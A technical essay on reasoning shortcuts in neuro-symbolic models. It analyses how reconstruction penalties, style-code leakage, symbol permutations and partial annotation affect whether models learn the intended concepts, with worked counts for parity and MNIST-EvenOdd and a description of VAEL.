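Some other penalties against collapse allow merges even at their minimum. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026), which describes a neuro-symbolic model for embodied AI, uses one that requires every dimension of the code to vary sufficiently across a batch of inputs. The paper points out that physically distinct states may still receive identical codes, because the penalty measures the spread of the whole batch. For example, if half the codes in a batch are −1 and the other half +1, the variance is 1, however many different states share each value.

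## When the decoder can do without the symbol

Proposition 6 depends on the separation premise, under which the symbols carry the digit and the style variables carry only handwriting. If the image determines both the true concepts g and the style s, perfect reconstruction amounts to recovering both from the concepts c and the style variables z. The average penalty is then

average R = −E[ log p(g | c, z) ] − E[ log p(s | g, c, z) ]

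In the first term, the decoder can use z as well as c to determine the digit. Marconato and colleagues remove z from that term by assuming separation. Without this assumption, perfect reconstruction only requires the combined code (c, z) to differ between objects, so several objects may share the same c.

Nothing in their model enforces the premise. Given an image, the encoder produces c and z independently of each other, but it computes both from the whole image, which shows the digit.

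### Hiding the digit in the style code

The merging in the toy training set maps images of 2 and images of 5 to "4". Suppose handwriting varies only in slant, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and the style code holds a single number. The encoder can add the digit to the slant, so a 2 with slant 0.3 gets the style code 2.3, and a 5 with the same slant gets 5.3. The decoder reads the digit from the whole part and the slant from the fractional part, and redraws both images perfectly. The sums stay correct because the rule does not use the style code. The model therefore minimises both the label loss and the reconstruction penalty with the two digits merged, whatever the weight η.

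A trained network would more likely use a separate number for the digit. The 2023 decoder has room for one, since it takes forty numbers for two digits and the symbols fill only twenty of them.

The correct extractor reaches the same minimum, but training may lead to the leak more easily. Suppose the label loss has already pushed the extractor into the merge. Giving 5 a new symbol would break the sum 4 + 5 = 9 unless the symbol for 4 changed at the same time. Changing the style code breaks no sums, so it is the easier way to lower the penalty.

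A developer can check for this leak without annotations by swapping the style codes of two images with the same symbol and decoding the results. The swap should change only the slant and thickness. If it turns a 2 into a 5, the style code also carries the digit.

### One symbol with two sets of probabilities

The decoder can also identify the digit from the symbols themselves if it receives their probabilities. In the earlier example, "4" has a probability of 0.9 for every 2 and 0.6 for every 5. If "7" has the remaining probability, the decoder receives (0.9, 0.1) for a 2 and (0.6, 0.4) for a 5, so it can tell the merged digits apart even if the style code contains only handwriting.

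The label loss discourages this to some extent. If the other digit in the pair is certain and "4" gives the right sum, a probability of 0.6 for "4" gives a label loss of 0.51, and training will raise the probability. But the gap between the two vectors can be very small. With probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99 for "4", the label losses are only 0.001 and 0.010, and a decoder can still learn to tell the vectors apart. This is easier if the decoder receives the network's outputs before the softmax, where the two differ by 2.3.

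In some tasks the leak does not make predictions any worse. A car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light will stop with probability one if the extractor assigns probability one to "red light", whatever probability it assigns to "pedestrian". An extractor could assign probability one to "red light" both for an image of a red light and for an image of a pedestrian, while giving "pedestrian" a probability of 0.1 for the first and 0.4 for the second. Rounded to yes or no, the symbols are the same for both images and wrong for the pedestrian, but the decoder can still draw the right object by using the difference between 0.1 and 0.4.

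### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

Researchers have studied this problem mostly in concept bottleneck models. Like neuro-symbolic models, these predict named concepts first and a label second, but they usually train on annotated concepts and learn the second step instead of using a fixed rule. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the mutual information between the label and the concept probabilities, given the rounded concepts. In the reconstruction setting, the image takes the place of the label.

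In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested how much information a concept's predicted probability carries beyond the concept itself. They trained a network to answer two questions about MNIST images, "is it a 4?" and "is it a 5?", using a subset that contained no 4s or 5s, so the right answer was always no. They then froze this network and trained a second one to predict from its two probabilities whether the digit was odd or even. Half the digits were odd, so the true answers to the two questions would have allowed only 50 per cent accuracy, the same as guessing, but the second network reached 69 per cent.

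This happens because a probability reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no. The "is it a 4?" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone predicted odd or even with 86 per cent accuracy. Nobody had trained the first network to pass this information on, but a reconstruction penalty trains the extractor to pass on whatever helps to redraw the image, so it encourages leakage more than this experiment did.

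A second experiment comes closer to that situation, because it trained both steps together. The label was positive if at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but one model had concepts for only two of them. The measure was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The two true concepts allow an AUC of at most 0.875, but the model scored 0.999, so its two concept outputs must have carried information about the third quantity. Mahinpei and colleagues then added a spare output with no assigned meaning, much like a style variable, to hold that information. The spare output did not reliably capture it or keep it out of the concept outputs, and in some runs it also picked up information about the two named concepts.

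Leakage tests continue to find the same weakness. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains each model on shuffled concept annotations, which keep their overall statistics but no longer carry information about the image or the label. A model that still predicts labels well must be getting its information some other way. The paper's new model showed no sign of leakage, while LF-CBM, a rival whose final step uses continuous concept activations, leaked strongly.

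Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is benign. Real lists of concepts are usually incomplete, so a model restricted to them may predict labels badly, and a model that leaks can still respond properly when a person corrects its concepts. This argument is weaker here. The decoder does need information about the handwriting, which the symbols lack, but leaking the digit to it does not improve label prediction and only removes the penalty meant to keep the symbols distinct.

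### Why reconstruction cannot sort the code by itself

One might hope that a model given enough unlabelled images would learn to represent the digit separately from the handwriting. Disentanglement research pursued a similar hope for years. In a disentangled code, changing one underlying factor, such as an object's position or colour, changes only one number.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without further assumptions. If there are two or more independent factors with a continuous distribution, there are infinitely many invertible ways to scramble them so that every new number depends on every old one but the joint distribution stays the same. A decoder can undo the scrambling before it generates the image, so the original and scrambled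 codes produce the same images equally often. A method trained only on images therefore cannot determine which code is the disentangled one.

In the simplest case, two independent factors u and v each have a standard normal distribution. The numbers (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2 are also independent and standard normal, but each mixes both factors. The theorem shows that the same kind of mixing is possible for other distributions, including uniform ones.

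The theorem does not apply directly to digit symbols because they are discrete, but a similar construction works. Suppose all ten digits are equally common and a style number z is positive for thick strokes. Whenever z is positive, the encoder shifts the symbol up by one, with 9 becoming 0. The symbols are still equally common and independent of z, and the decoder can reverse the shift because it receives z. Reconstruction is as good as before, although "3" now means a thin 3 or a thick 2. Only the labels can rule this out, and only where the training sums leave no shortcut.

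Locatello and colleagues note that their result covers arbitrary ways of generating data, and that real data may have structure that a suitable model can exploit. They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets with 50 random seeds for each setting. The random seed and the tuning mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels. Their longer account, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that measures of disentanglement do not always agree.

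Researchers have since mostly looked for assumptions strong enough that the theorem no longer applies. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) assumes that small changes in different factors move the image in perpendicular directions. It proves that, under this and some further technical conditions, images alone determine the factors, up to their order and the scale on which each is measured. The factors may be statistically dependent, as long as every combination of values can occur. If they are independent, at most one may be Gaussian, which excludes the example with u and v.

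The impossibility theorem allows for success under extra assumptions, so this result is better described as a way around the theorem than as a challenge to it, which is how Simon and colleagues present it. Either way, the gain for symbols is limited, because the condition uses derivatives and there are no small steps between symbols such as 3 and 4.

### Decoders that ignore the code

A decoder can also be so capable that it hardly needs the code. The 2023 decoder outputs all pixels at once, so everything it draws has to come from the code. Other decoders draw one pixel at a time, based on the pixels already drawn. During training, such a decoder receives the correct earlier pixels, and half a digit is usually enough to identify the digit.

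This greatly reduces the loss from merging. If two equally common images share a code and differ in 100 pixels, a decoder that treats pixels separately incurs a loss of 69, as calculated earlier. A sequential decoder incurs a loss of only 0.69, at the first pixel where the images differ, because that pixel identifies the image. The extractor is therefore under correspondingly little pressure to give the images different codes.

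With R(x) alone, the symbol is still worth using because it lowers the loss by 0.69 without any penalty. A full variational objective also penalizes information in the code. Separating the two images adds a penalty of at least 0.69, so the decoder can ignore the code without increasing the total loss. Researchers call this posterior collapse. Reconstructions then look excellent even though the symbols have no influence on them, so image quality is not evidence that the symbols are sound. A better check is to swap the symbols of two images before decoding. If nothing changes, the decoder is not using them.

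### Restricting what reaches the decoder

The most obvious remedy for a leaking style code is to limit how much information it can hold. Its values have to be noisy or coarse because, as the slant example showed, even one exact number can encode the digit as well as the style. Even then, a single yes-or-no variable can separate two merged digits. A code too small for the handwriting also blurs every reconstruction, and the extractor can then reduce the reconstruction error by using symbols to describe handwriting.

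Pulling the style code more strongly towards its prior is more flexible. The β-VAE, one of the six methods that Locatello and colleagues tested, multiplies the Kullback-Leibler divergence by an adjustable weight. Suppose the encoder distinguishes merged 2s from 5s by a style number with mean −0.95 or 0.95 and standard deviation 0.3, so that fewer than one draw in a thousand lands on the wrong side of zero. This marker has a divergence of 1.2 from a standard normal prior, and it lowers the reconstruction loss by 69 if the images differ in 100 pixels. The weight would have to reach about 58 before the marker no longer reduced the total loss. By the same calculation, a marker for a handwriting feature that changes only 30 pixels lowers the reconstruction loss by 21 and stops reducing the total loss at a weight of about 17. As the weight rises, the style code therefore loses the handwriting well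 before it loses the digit.

A weak pull helps in principle. If the divergence applies only to the style code, the symbols can carry the digit without increasing the divergence, so the correct extractor scores better than the leaking one by 1.2 times the weight. But that margin is small compared with a penalty that starts above 1,000, and a model already stuck in a merge may never reach the better solution.

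Another of the tested methods starts with a very tight style code and loosens it during training, which could even backfire. According to Locatello and colleagues, this is meant to make the encoder first learn whatever reduces the reconstruction error most. If the symbols have merged two digits by then, the encoder is likely to start by recording in the style code which of the two is in the image.

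Hard symbols prevent the decoder from reading the probabilities directly. If the decoder receives only the most likely symbol, it cannot tell the vectors (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) apart. If it receives a random draw instead, it can guess the object correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. To improve on this, the extractor has to move the two sets of probabilities further apart until the objects really do have different symbols, which is the purpose of the penalty. The drawback is that discrete draws produce noisy or biased gradients. Hard symbols also conflict with smoothing, a remedy that keeps the extractor from becoming too certain. Marconato and colleagues point out in their 2026 overview that smoothing makes the concepts less informative, while reconstruction needs them to be as informative as possible.

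Hard symbols don't stop leakage through the style code either, and large sets of them can leak on their own. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about MNIST images than one would expect. A single symbol with ten possible values can carry little extra information, but the 21 concepts of BDD-OIA have over two million combinations, and an extractor can store extra information in any concept that the traffic rules leave undetermined.

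*GlanceNets* (2022), a concept model with an encoder and a decoder, instead rejects unfamiliar inputs. After training on only 4s and 5s, it rejects an 8 because the decoder reconstructs it badly, and a 3 because its code lies too far from those of the training digits. This does not help when the model merges two digits that both occur in training.

### Pairs of images that share a digit

Pairs of images provide information that single images lack. If two images show the same digit in different handwriting, whatever stays the same should go into the symbol and whatever changes into the style code. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) proved a version of this idea in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. They assume that both images come from the same invertible process, that the content is identical in both, and that a random subset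 of the style variables changes. A suitable model then recovers the content up to an invertible function, even if style depends on content.

An invertible function on ten digits is a permutation, so a discrete version of the theorem would rule out merging digits. The published proof covers only continuous content, although von Kügelgen and colleagues expect the result to hold more widely.

Training the decoder to draw one image of a digit from its own style code and the symbol of another image of the same digit discourages the extractor from putting handwriting into the symbol. It does not remove the digit from the style code, because that code still comes from an image of the right digit. Pairs of different digits in the same handwriting, such as a 2 and a 5, would remove it. If the decoder has to draw the 5 from the symbol of the 5 and the style code of the 2, it can get the digit only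 from the symbol. But this requires finding or making images with matching handwriting.

Pairs that share a digit are much easier to get, since a program can make them by shifting, stretching or thickening an existing image. Contrastive learning uses such pairs without a decoder. Marconato and colleagues consider contrastive learning considerably easier to train than reconstruction and similar in effect, but it has no formal guarantee against shortcuts.

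Choosing the alterations also takes some human judgement, because a person decides which ones should leave the meaning unchanged. Von Kügelgen and colleagues describe this choice as arguably a form of weak supervision. If no alteration changes the thickness of the strokes, thickness counts as content and may end up in the symbol. An alteration that goes too far changes the digit itself. For example, a 6 turned upside down is a 9, and a model trained on that pair learns to treat the two as the same.

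## Why permuted symbols reconstruct just as well

Even if nothing leaks and no two objects share a symbol, the symbols may still be swapped. Suppose the extractor in the self-driving car swaps pedestrians and red lights, which leaves every decision unchanged. The decoder then has to learn to draw a pedestrian when it receives "red light" and vice versa, which is no harder than learning the correct pairing.

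To put this generally, let π be a permutation of the concept vectors that preserves labels, so that rule(π(c)) = rule(c) for every c. Take any extractor and decoder, apply π to the extractor's output, and undo it with the inverse π⁻¹ where the code enters the decoder:

p′(c | x) = p(π⁻¹(c) | x) and p′(x | c, z) = p(x | π⁻¹(c), z)

1. The probability of a label is the total over all concept vectors that produce it. The permutation only moves probability between vectors with the same label, so every total stays the same, and so does the label loss.
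2. The decoder acts on the same codes as before, with the same probabilities, so R(x) stays the same for every input.
3. The total loss, −log p(y | x) + η R(x), is therefore unchanged for every weight η.

These steps hold even when the losses are above their minimum and the extractor is uncertain. A permutation can also be a shortcut if it preserves labels only for the combinations that occur in training. In that case, the intended and permuted extractors still have equal losses once both make definite assignments. Their losses may differ earlier in training, while the extractor still gives some probability to other combinations.

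### What could break the tie

The argument assumes that the decoder can learn the new names. If a permutation only renames the symbols for single objects, this takes no extra capacity. The decoder's first layer has a set of weights for each symbol, so it can undo a swap of two symbols by swapping their weights. A permutation of whole concept vectors can be harder to undo, because one digit of the code may then depend on several objects, and a small decoder might not have enough capacity.

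A developer could also fix the decoder in advance. If the decoder already draws a 3 when it receives "3", an extractor that maps an image of a 3 to a different symbol would incur a high reconstruction loss. But someone has to build that decoder or train it on labeled digits, which amounts to supplying concept labels.

The other premise is that the loss does not favor some concept values over others. This is true of R(x). It is also true of the full variational objective if its prior gives all symbols equal probability, because the divergence then depends on how uncertain the extractor is, not on which symbols it picks. Unequal prior probabilities can make the loss lower for the right names. For example, if a data set contains only 0s and 5s, with twice as many 0s, and the prior gives "0" a probability of two thirds, a confident extractor has an average divergence of 0.64 with the right names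 and 0.87 with the names exchanged. This works only if the developer knows the frequencies and they differ enough to matter.

### Counting the assignments that remain

In their two 2023 papers, Marconato and colleagues count the deterministic optima. These are the mappings that assign one predicted vector to each true concept vector and attain the best possible training loss. The basic formulas assume that the extractor can realise any mapping and that the training data cover every combination of concepts.

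Suppose n concept vectors produce a given label. A mapping gets this label right if it sends each of the n vectors to one of the same n vectors. Without reconstruction, each vector has n possible destinations wherever the others go, so there are nⁿ ways to do this. With perfect reconstruction, no two vectors may share a destination. The first then has n choices, the second n − 1, and so on, which gives n! ways. The choices for different labels are independent, so the totals are products over all labels y:

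labels only: ∏ n(y)^n(y)

labels and reconstruction: ∏ n(y)!

In three-bit parity, the vectors 000, 011, 101 and 110 have label 0, and 001, 010, 100 and 111 have label 1. Each label has n = 4 vectors, so there are 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 optimal mappings without reconstruction and 4! × 4! = 576 with it. Reconstruction removes over 99 per cent of the mappings, but it leaves 575 shortcuts alongside the intended mapping, all of them permutations.

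The number of mappings soon becomes enormous. In MNIST-Addition with all hundred digit pairs, each sum can come from between one and ten pairs, and there are about 5 × 10⁷⁸ mappings without reconstruction and 10⁴⁹ with it. For the full BDD-OIA driving task, Marconato and colleagues count about 10⁹⁰³ mappings. Replacing the powers in that count with factorials would still leave about 10⁷³⁰.

Both products equal one only if every label has a single concept vector. So for an unrestricted extractor with complete data, if the labels alone leave the symbols ambiguous, adding reconstruction does not fully determine them.

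These figures cover only definite assignments. With labels alone, DeepProbLog and the semantic loss also allow mixtures, in which an extractor divides its probability between two optimal mappings and still gets every label right. These models cannot represent some mixtures because they predict each concept independently. For instance, to mix 00 and 11 equally for the first two bits, the extractor would have to give each bit a probability of one half, which would also produce 01 and 10, and those have the wrong parity. When the data are complete, perfect reconstruction leaves no spare codes and so excludes all mixtures. The remaining models are certain of their symbols, but the symbols may still be wrong.

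### The parity experiment

Marconato and colleagues tested this in their March 2023 paper by training a DeepProbLog model on three-bit parity twice, once with labels only and once with the reconstruction term. Both models reached an optimum and predicted the parity correctly, and the second also reconstructed its input, but both learned the wrong concepts.

The paper shows only one solution for each objective, so it establishes that such shortcuts arise in training but not how often. The later study measures how often, but only for training without reconstruction. Marconato and colleagues collected 30 near-optimal parity models for each of the three designs, and every model had learned a shortcut.

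### Simplicity and initialisation

The number of optima does not determine which one training will reach. Copying three bits looks simpler than most of the alternatives, so training may be more likely to reach it.

A bias towards simple networks could well favour 24 of the 576 mappings, but it gives no reason to expect the intended one over the other 23. In these 24, each concept copies or flips a single bit, while in the remaining 552 at least one concept depends on several bits at once. The extractor can put the bits in any of six orders. Flipping two bits leaves the parity unchanged, so for each order it can flip either none of the bits or any two, which gives four options.

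Random initialisation doesn't separate the intended mapping from the other simple ones either. Suppose the extractor has two output units for each bit, one for 0 and one for 1, and the starting weights of all six units come from the same distribution. Reordering or flipping the concepts then only exchanges output units. For every starting point that leads to the intended mapping, there are 23 equally likely ones that lead to the other simple mappings, so the intended mapping has a probability of at most 1 in 24. On average, 30 runs would produce at most 1.25 correct models, so it is not surprising that none of the 30 was correct.

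Swapping the output weights for "3" and "8" renames the two digits without changing the number of parameters or the size of the weights, so weight decay, which penalises large weights, gives both networks the same penalty. But "3" and "8" are not interchangeable in addition, so training may still favour some names over others while the extractor is uncertain.

*Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) examines this question by training models from scratch and checking whether a symmetry of the rule connects each shortcut they learn to the intended assignment. If such a symmetry exists, the rule does not favor either assignment during training. Otherwise, the shortcut needs another explanation.

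Pretraining on images does not necessarily help a model match its outputs to the right concepts. For BDD-OIA, Marconato and colleagues trained their extractor on features from an object detector pretrained on annotated images. These features should make it easy to tell a pedestrian from a traffic light, but the layers on top still have to learn from the driving decisions which output stands for which concept.

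### Processing objects separately

A factorised extractor rules out the permutations it cannot express. Suppose each bit in three-bit parity has its own network. Each concept can then only copy or flip its bit, since a concept that ignored its bit would get the parity wrong for some inputs. The number of flips must be even, which leaves four mappings. All four are one-to-one, so adding reconstruction removes none of them.

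If the same network processes every bit, only the intended mapping gives the correct parity for every input. The input 000 has parity 0, and three copies of one symbol have parity 0 only if that symbol is 0. The network must therefore map 0 to 0, and given that, it must map 1 to 1 to get the parity of 001 right. Consistent with this, none of the near-optimal parity models had a shortcut when Marconato and colleagues used a factorised extractor. The result depends on the number of bits being odd. With two bits, a shared network could flip both without changing the parity, and a decoder could reverse the flips.

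The decoder can impose the same restriction. If one shared decoder reconstructs each bit from its concept alone, perfect reconstruction requires every concept to be the same one-to-one function of its bit, even if the extractor processes all the bits together. The concepts must then either copy all three bits or flip all three, and flipping all three changes the parity.

### Sixteen pairs of digits

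MNIST-EvenOdd is the version of MNIST-Addition with 16 training pairs. Its sums of even digits are 0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12, and its sums of odd digits are 1 + 5 = 6, 3 + 7 = 10, 1 + 9 = 10 and 3 + 9 = 12. Each pair occurs in both orders.

For an extractor that processes both images together, the formulas must account for the incomplete training data. If only m of the n vectors with a given label occur in training, there are nᵐ ways to map them without reconstruction and n!/(n − m)! with it. Four training pairs have the sum 6, which 7 codes can produce; eight have the sum 10, with 9 codes; and four have the sum 12, with 7 codes. Without reconstruction, this gives 7⁴ × 9⁸ × 7⁴, or about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ mappings. Reconstructing whole pairs reduces this to 840 × 362,880 × 840, or about 2.6 × 10¹¹.

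A shared digit network has far fewer options. There is no compact formula for this case, but the problem is small enough to solve by hand. Let α(d) be the symbol for digit d, and write a for α(4). The even sums then determine the other even digits one after another:

- α(6) = 10 − a, from 4 + 6 = 10
- α(8) = 12 − a, from 4 + 8 = 12
- α(0) = 6 − α(6) = a − 4, from 0 + 6 = 6
- α(2) = 10 − α(8) = a − 2, from 2 + 8 = 10

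Every symbol must lie between 0 and 9. Since α(0) cannot be negative, a is at least 4, and any value from 4 to 9 works. The odd digits follow the same pattern, with 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3 in place of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, so one table covers both groups.

| Row | 0 (or 5) | 2 (or 7) | 4 (or 9) | 6 (or 1) | 8 (or 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
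| 7 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 8 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 3 |

The intended mapping uses row 4 for the even digits and row 9 for the odd ones. The two groups share no sums, so the extractor can use any of six rows for each group, giving 6 × 6 = 36 mappings.

Marconato and colleagues incorrectly give the number as 7 × 7 = 49. They exclude 0, 1 and 3 from ten candidate values for α(8). But α(8) = 3 is valid and gives row 9. They also keep two impossible values, since α(8) = 2 would require α(4) = 10 and α(8) = 9 would require α(0) = −1. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino confirm the smaller number in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*. Their program lists every mapping that satisfies the sums and finds 35 shortcuts besides the intended mapping.

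A decoder that draws whole pairs needs a different code for each of the 16 training pairs. This excludes rows 5, 6 and 7, which give some pair and its reverse the same code. Row 5, for example, turns both (4, 6) and (6, 4) into (5, 5). Rows 4, 8 and 9 remain, so there are nine combinations to check. Using the same row for both groups fails, because each even pair then shares its code with an odd one. Combining rows 4 and 8 fails too. With row 4 for the even digits and row 8 for the odd ones, (2, 8) and (1, 9) both become (2, 8), and the reverse combination has the same problem. That leaves the four mappings that use row 9 for one group and row 4 or row 8 for the other.

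A decoder that draws single digits requires ten different symbols. Row 8 fails because it uses "4" twice, so one group must use row 4 and the other row 9. This leaves two mappings, the intended one and one that adds 5 to every digit and drops the tens, so that 0 becomes 5 and 6 becomes 1.

| Extractor | Labels only | With a whole-pair decoder | With a shared single-digit decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
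| Processes both images together | about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ | about 2.6 × 10¹¹ | 2 |
| Same network for each image | 36 | 4 | 2 |

The last column is the same for both extractors. With a shared single-digit decoder, a symbol must stand for the same digit in both positions, and there are only ten symbols for ten digits. Even an extractor that takes both images as input must therefore assign each digit the same symbol in both positions.

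Under the one remaining shortcut, the model names all ten digits wrongly, so it can have a concept F1 of zero despite perfect labels and perfect reconstructions. No refinement of the training method can reliably prevent this. Another country could use our ten shapes but write zero as 5, one as 6, and so on, always five places further along and wrapping around after 9. People there could use the same training set of images and sums, but where we read 0 + 6 = 6, they would read 5 + 1 = 6. A method that receives only images and sums must behave identically in both countries, so any bias towards the right names in one would favour the wrong names in the other. Digit frequencies do not help, because each digit appears in as many of the sums as its counterpart.

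### Adding a few concept labels

Annotating some of the concepts provides the missing information. Suppose an annotator supplies the true concepts for ν of the n vectors that produce a label. This fixes where those ν vectors go. Marconato and colleagues derive the number of remaining mappings, again as products over all labels:

labels and annotations: ∏ n(y)^(n(y) − ν(y))

labels, annotations and reconstruction: ∏ (n(y) − ν(y))!

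For three-bit parity with an unrestricted extractor, the formulas give the following numbers.

| Annotated vectors per label | Without reconstruction | With reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65,536 | 576 |
| 1 | 4,096 | 36 |
| 2 | 256 | 4 |
| 3 | 16 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

Reconstruction saves only one annotated vector per label, because the last vector has just one free code left. In MNIST-Addition with all hundred pairs, an unrestricted extractor needs annotations for 98 different pairs without reconstruction and 81 with it. As Marconato and colleagues point out, the annotation required grows in proportion to the number of possible concept combinations, which grows exponentially with the number of concepts.

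A factorised extractor needs far fewer annotations, because labelling a digit once fixes its symbol in every pair. In MNIST-EvenOdd without reconstruction, annotating one even digit and one odd digit is enough, because each selects a row of the table. Marconato and colleagues annotated 4 and 9, which in theory leaves only the intended mapping, although training often failed to find it. With a whole-pair decoder, annotating any one even digit is enough, because only the intended mapping uses row 4 for the even digits. Annotating one odd digit is not enough, because the even digits could still use row 8. With a single-digit decoder, annotating any one digit is enough, because the two remaining mappings differ on all ten digits.

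Takemura and colleagues automate the choice of what to annotate. Their procedure finds a shortcut, fixes one symbol that the shortcut gets wrong, and repeats until no shortcut remains. When mappings did not have to be one-to-one, it fixed two digits for MNIST-EvenOdd, which agrees with the calculation above. For BDD-OIA it had to fix all 21 concepts, but the researchers described that task with only eight handmade samples, so the full data set might need fewer.

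### A test based on swaps

Checking every permutation quickly becomes impractical, since ten symbols have 3,628,800 permutations but only 45 pairs that could be swapped. Takemura and colleagues therefore study a simpler condition called discrimination. A set of constraints is discriminative if swapping two symbols in a valid mapping never produces another valid mapping. They apply this condition to one-to-one mappings, which are also the mappings a shared single-object decoder allows.

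One experiment by Marconato and colleagues uses the products 0 × 1 = 0, 0 × 2 = 0 and 1 × 3 = 3. Exchanging the symbols for 1 and 3 leaves all three products correct, so reconstruction cannot rule out the exchange. Asking the model for the sum as well rules it out, because the model would compute 0 + 1 as 0 + 3 and answer 3 instead of 1.

Passing the test is necessary for excluding shortcuts, because if the intended mapping is the only valid one, any swap produces an invalid one. Takemura and colleagues show that passing is not sufficient, using three objects whose symbols must increase by one at each step, with 2 followed by 0. The intended symbols are 0, 1 and 2, but 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 also satisfy the constraints. Exchanging any two symbols violates the constraints, so the test detects neither shortcut.

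The paper attributes this failure to longer cycles, in which three or more symbols change places in a ring. But the swap test can also miss shortcuts without such cycles, as it does in MNIST-EvenOdd. Its remaining shortcut exchanges 0 with 5, 1 with 6, 2 with 7, 3 with 8 and 4 with 9. The sums stay correct only when all five exchanges happen together, so the task passes the swap test even though it has a shortcut that reconstruction cannot remove.

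A failed test is also only the first step in diagnosing the problem. The paper's first example has four digits and two constraints, 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3. Eight one-to-one mappings satisfy both constraints, the intended one and seven shortcuts, including one that exchanges 1 and 2. Fixing the symbol for 1 leaves only two mappings, the intended one and one that exchanges 0 and 3, according to the list in the appendix of the extended version, although the introduction says four remain. Annotating 0 or 3 as well leaves only the intended mapping.

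A program has to search directly for other valid mappings to give a definite answer. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether the intended mapping is the only valid one is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large problem, but each search on their eight benchmarks took about half a second or less. The results also indicate where reconstruction could be enough. In MNIST-Half, which uses the digits 0 to 4 and the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4, the labels allow two shortcuts. One gives 2 and 4 the same symbol and the other merges 1 and 3, so requiring one-to-one mappings removes both. The same requirement removed all the shortcuts in one other arithmetic task, but not in the remaining six benchmarks. For the two driving tasks, the search reached its limit of 10,000 mappings with or without the requirement.

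## Generative neuro-symbolic models

A neuro-symbolic predictor with a reconstruction penalty is still a predictor. *EM-NeSy* (2026) describes such predictors as models with hidden symbols, but they take the image as given. A generative model also describes how the image comes about:

p(x, y, c, z) = p(c) p(z) p(x | c, z) p(y | c)

The prior p(c) is the probability of each combination of symbols before seeing an image, and p(z) is the same for the style variables. The decoder supplies p(x | c, z) and the rule supplies p(y | c). Marconato and colleagues assume in their theory of the penalty that data are generated this way, but the predictors they study do not model this process. A developer with a model of the process can generate a new image by choosing symbols and a style and passing them to the decoder.

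The variational training objective for such a model is

E[ log p(x | c, z) ] + E[ log p(y | c) ] − KL( q(c, z | x) ‖ p(c) p(z) )

The first two terms, which reward faithful reconstruction and correct labels, have close equivalents in a penalised predictor. Only the divergence from the prior is new, so if generative training produces better symbols than the penalty does, that term must be the cause.

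The second term causes a practical problem because a fixed rule makes p(y | c) either 1 or 0, so its logarithm is minus infinity whenever the encoder draws symbols that give the wrong label. VAEL, which most later work in this area builds on or uses as a comparison, avoids this by summing the probabilities of all symbols that give the right label before taking the logarithm.

### How VAEL works

*VAEL* (Misino, Marra and Sansone, 2022) combines a variational autoencoder with ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts have probabilities. Its input might be an image of a 3 and a 2, labelled with their sum, 5.

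1. The encoder takes the whole image of 28 by 56 pixels, but not the label. It outputs a Gaussian distribution over 23 numbers, from which the program draws one set of values. Fifteen of the numbers form the symbolic code. The other eight form the free code, which holds the style.
2. A small network turns the symbolic code into twenty probabilities, ten for the left digit and ten for the right. Each belongs to a fact in the ProbLog program, such as "the left digit is 3".
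3. ProbLog combines these facts into possible worlds. A possible world is one complete choice of facts together with everything that follows from them under the rules. For two digits there are a hundred worlds, one for each pair.
4. As in DeepProbLog, the program adds up the worlds that fit a label to get the label's probability.
5. The program draws one world, using the Gumbel-Softmax relaxation, and the decoder turns this world and the free code into an image.

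For example, suppose the left digit is "3" with probability 0.9 and "1" with probability 0.1, and the right digit is "2" with probability 0.7 and "4" with probability 0.3. Two worlds have the sum 5: (3, 2) with probability 0.63 and (1, 4) with probability 0.03. The label 5 therefore has probability 0.66.

The training objective has three terms:

E[ log p(x | z, w) ] + E[ log p(y | s) ] − KL( q(s, z | x) ‖ p(s, z) )

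Here s is the symbolic code, z is the free code and w is the world. The decoder's output is the centre of a Laplace distribution, so the first term amounts to the sum of the absolute pixel differences between the original and the reconstruction. The second term is the logarithm of the label's probability from step 4. The third term uses a standard Gaussian as the prior for both codes.

The paper's training algorithm differs slightly from its derivation. The derivation draws the world only from those that fit the correct label, while the algorithm draws from all worlds. In the example, restricting the draw to worlds with the sum 5 would raise the probability of (3, 2) from 0.63 to 0.95. The two versions are the same once the model gives the correct label a probability of one.

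In a true lower bound on the probability of the data, all three terms have equal weight. Misino and colleagues tuned the weights instead. For digits, they chose 0.1 for reconstruction, 1 for the label and 0.00001 for the divergence, which was the smallest value they tried. With these weights, training VAEL on digits is nearly the same as training a predictor with a reconstruction penalty and η = 0.1. The free code is also almost unconstrained, so the objective does little to stop it from encoding the digits' identity.

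VAEL differs more from a predictor after training, when it can generate images. To generate an image, VAEL draws both codes from the standard Gaussian, turns the symbolic code into a world and decodes it. To generate a pair with a given sum, it uses ProbLog to get a world that fits this sum. To generate pairs that satisfy a different rule, a developer replaces the ProbLog program without changing the networks.

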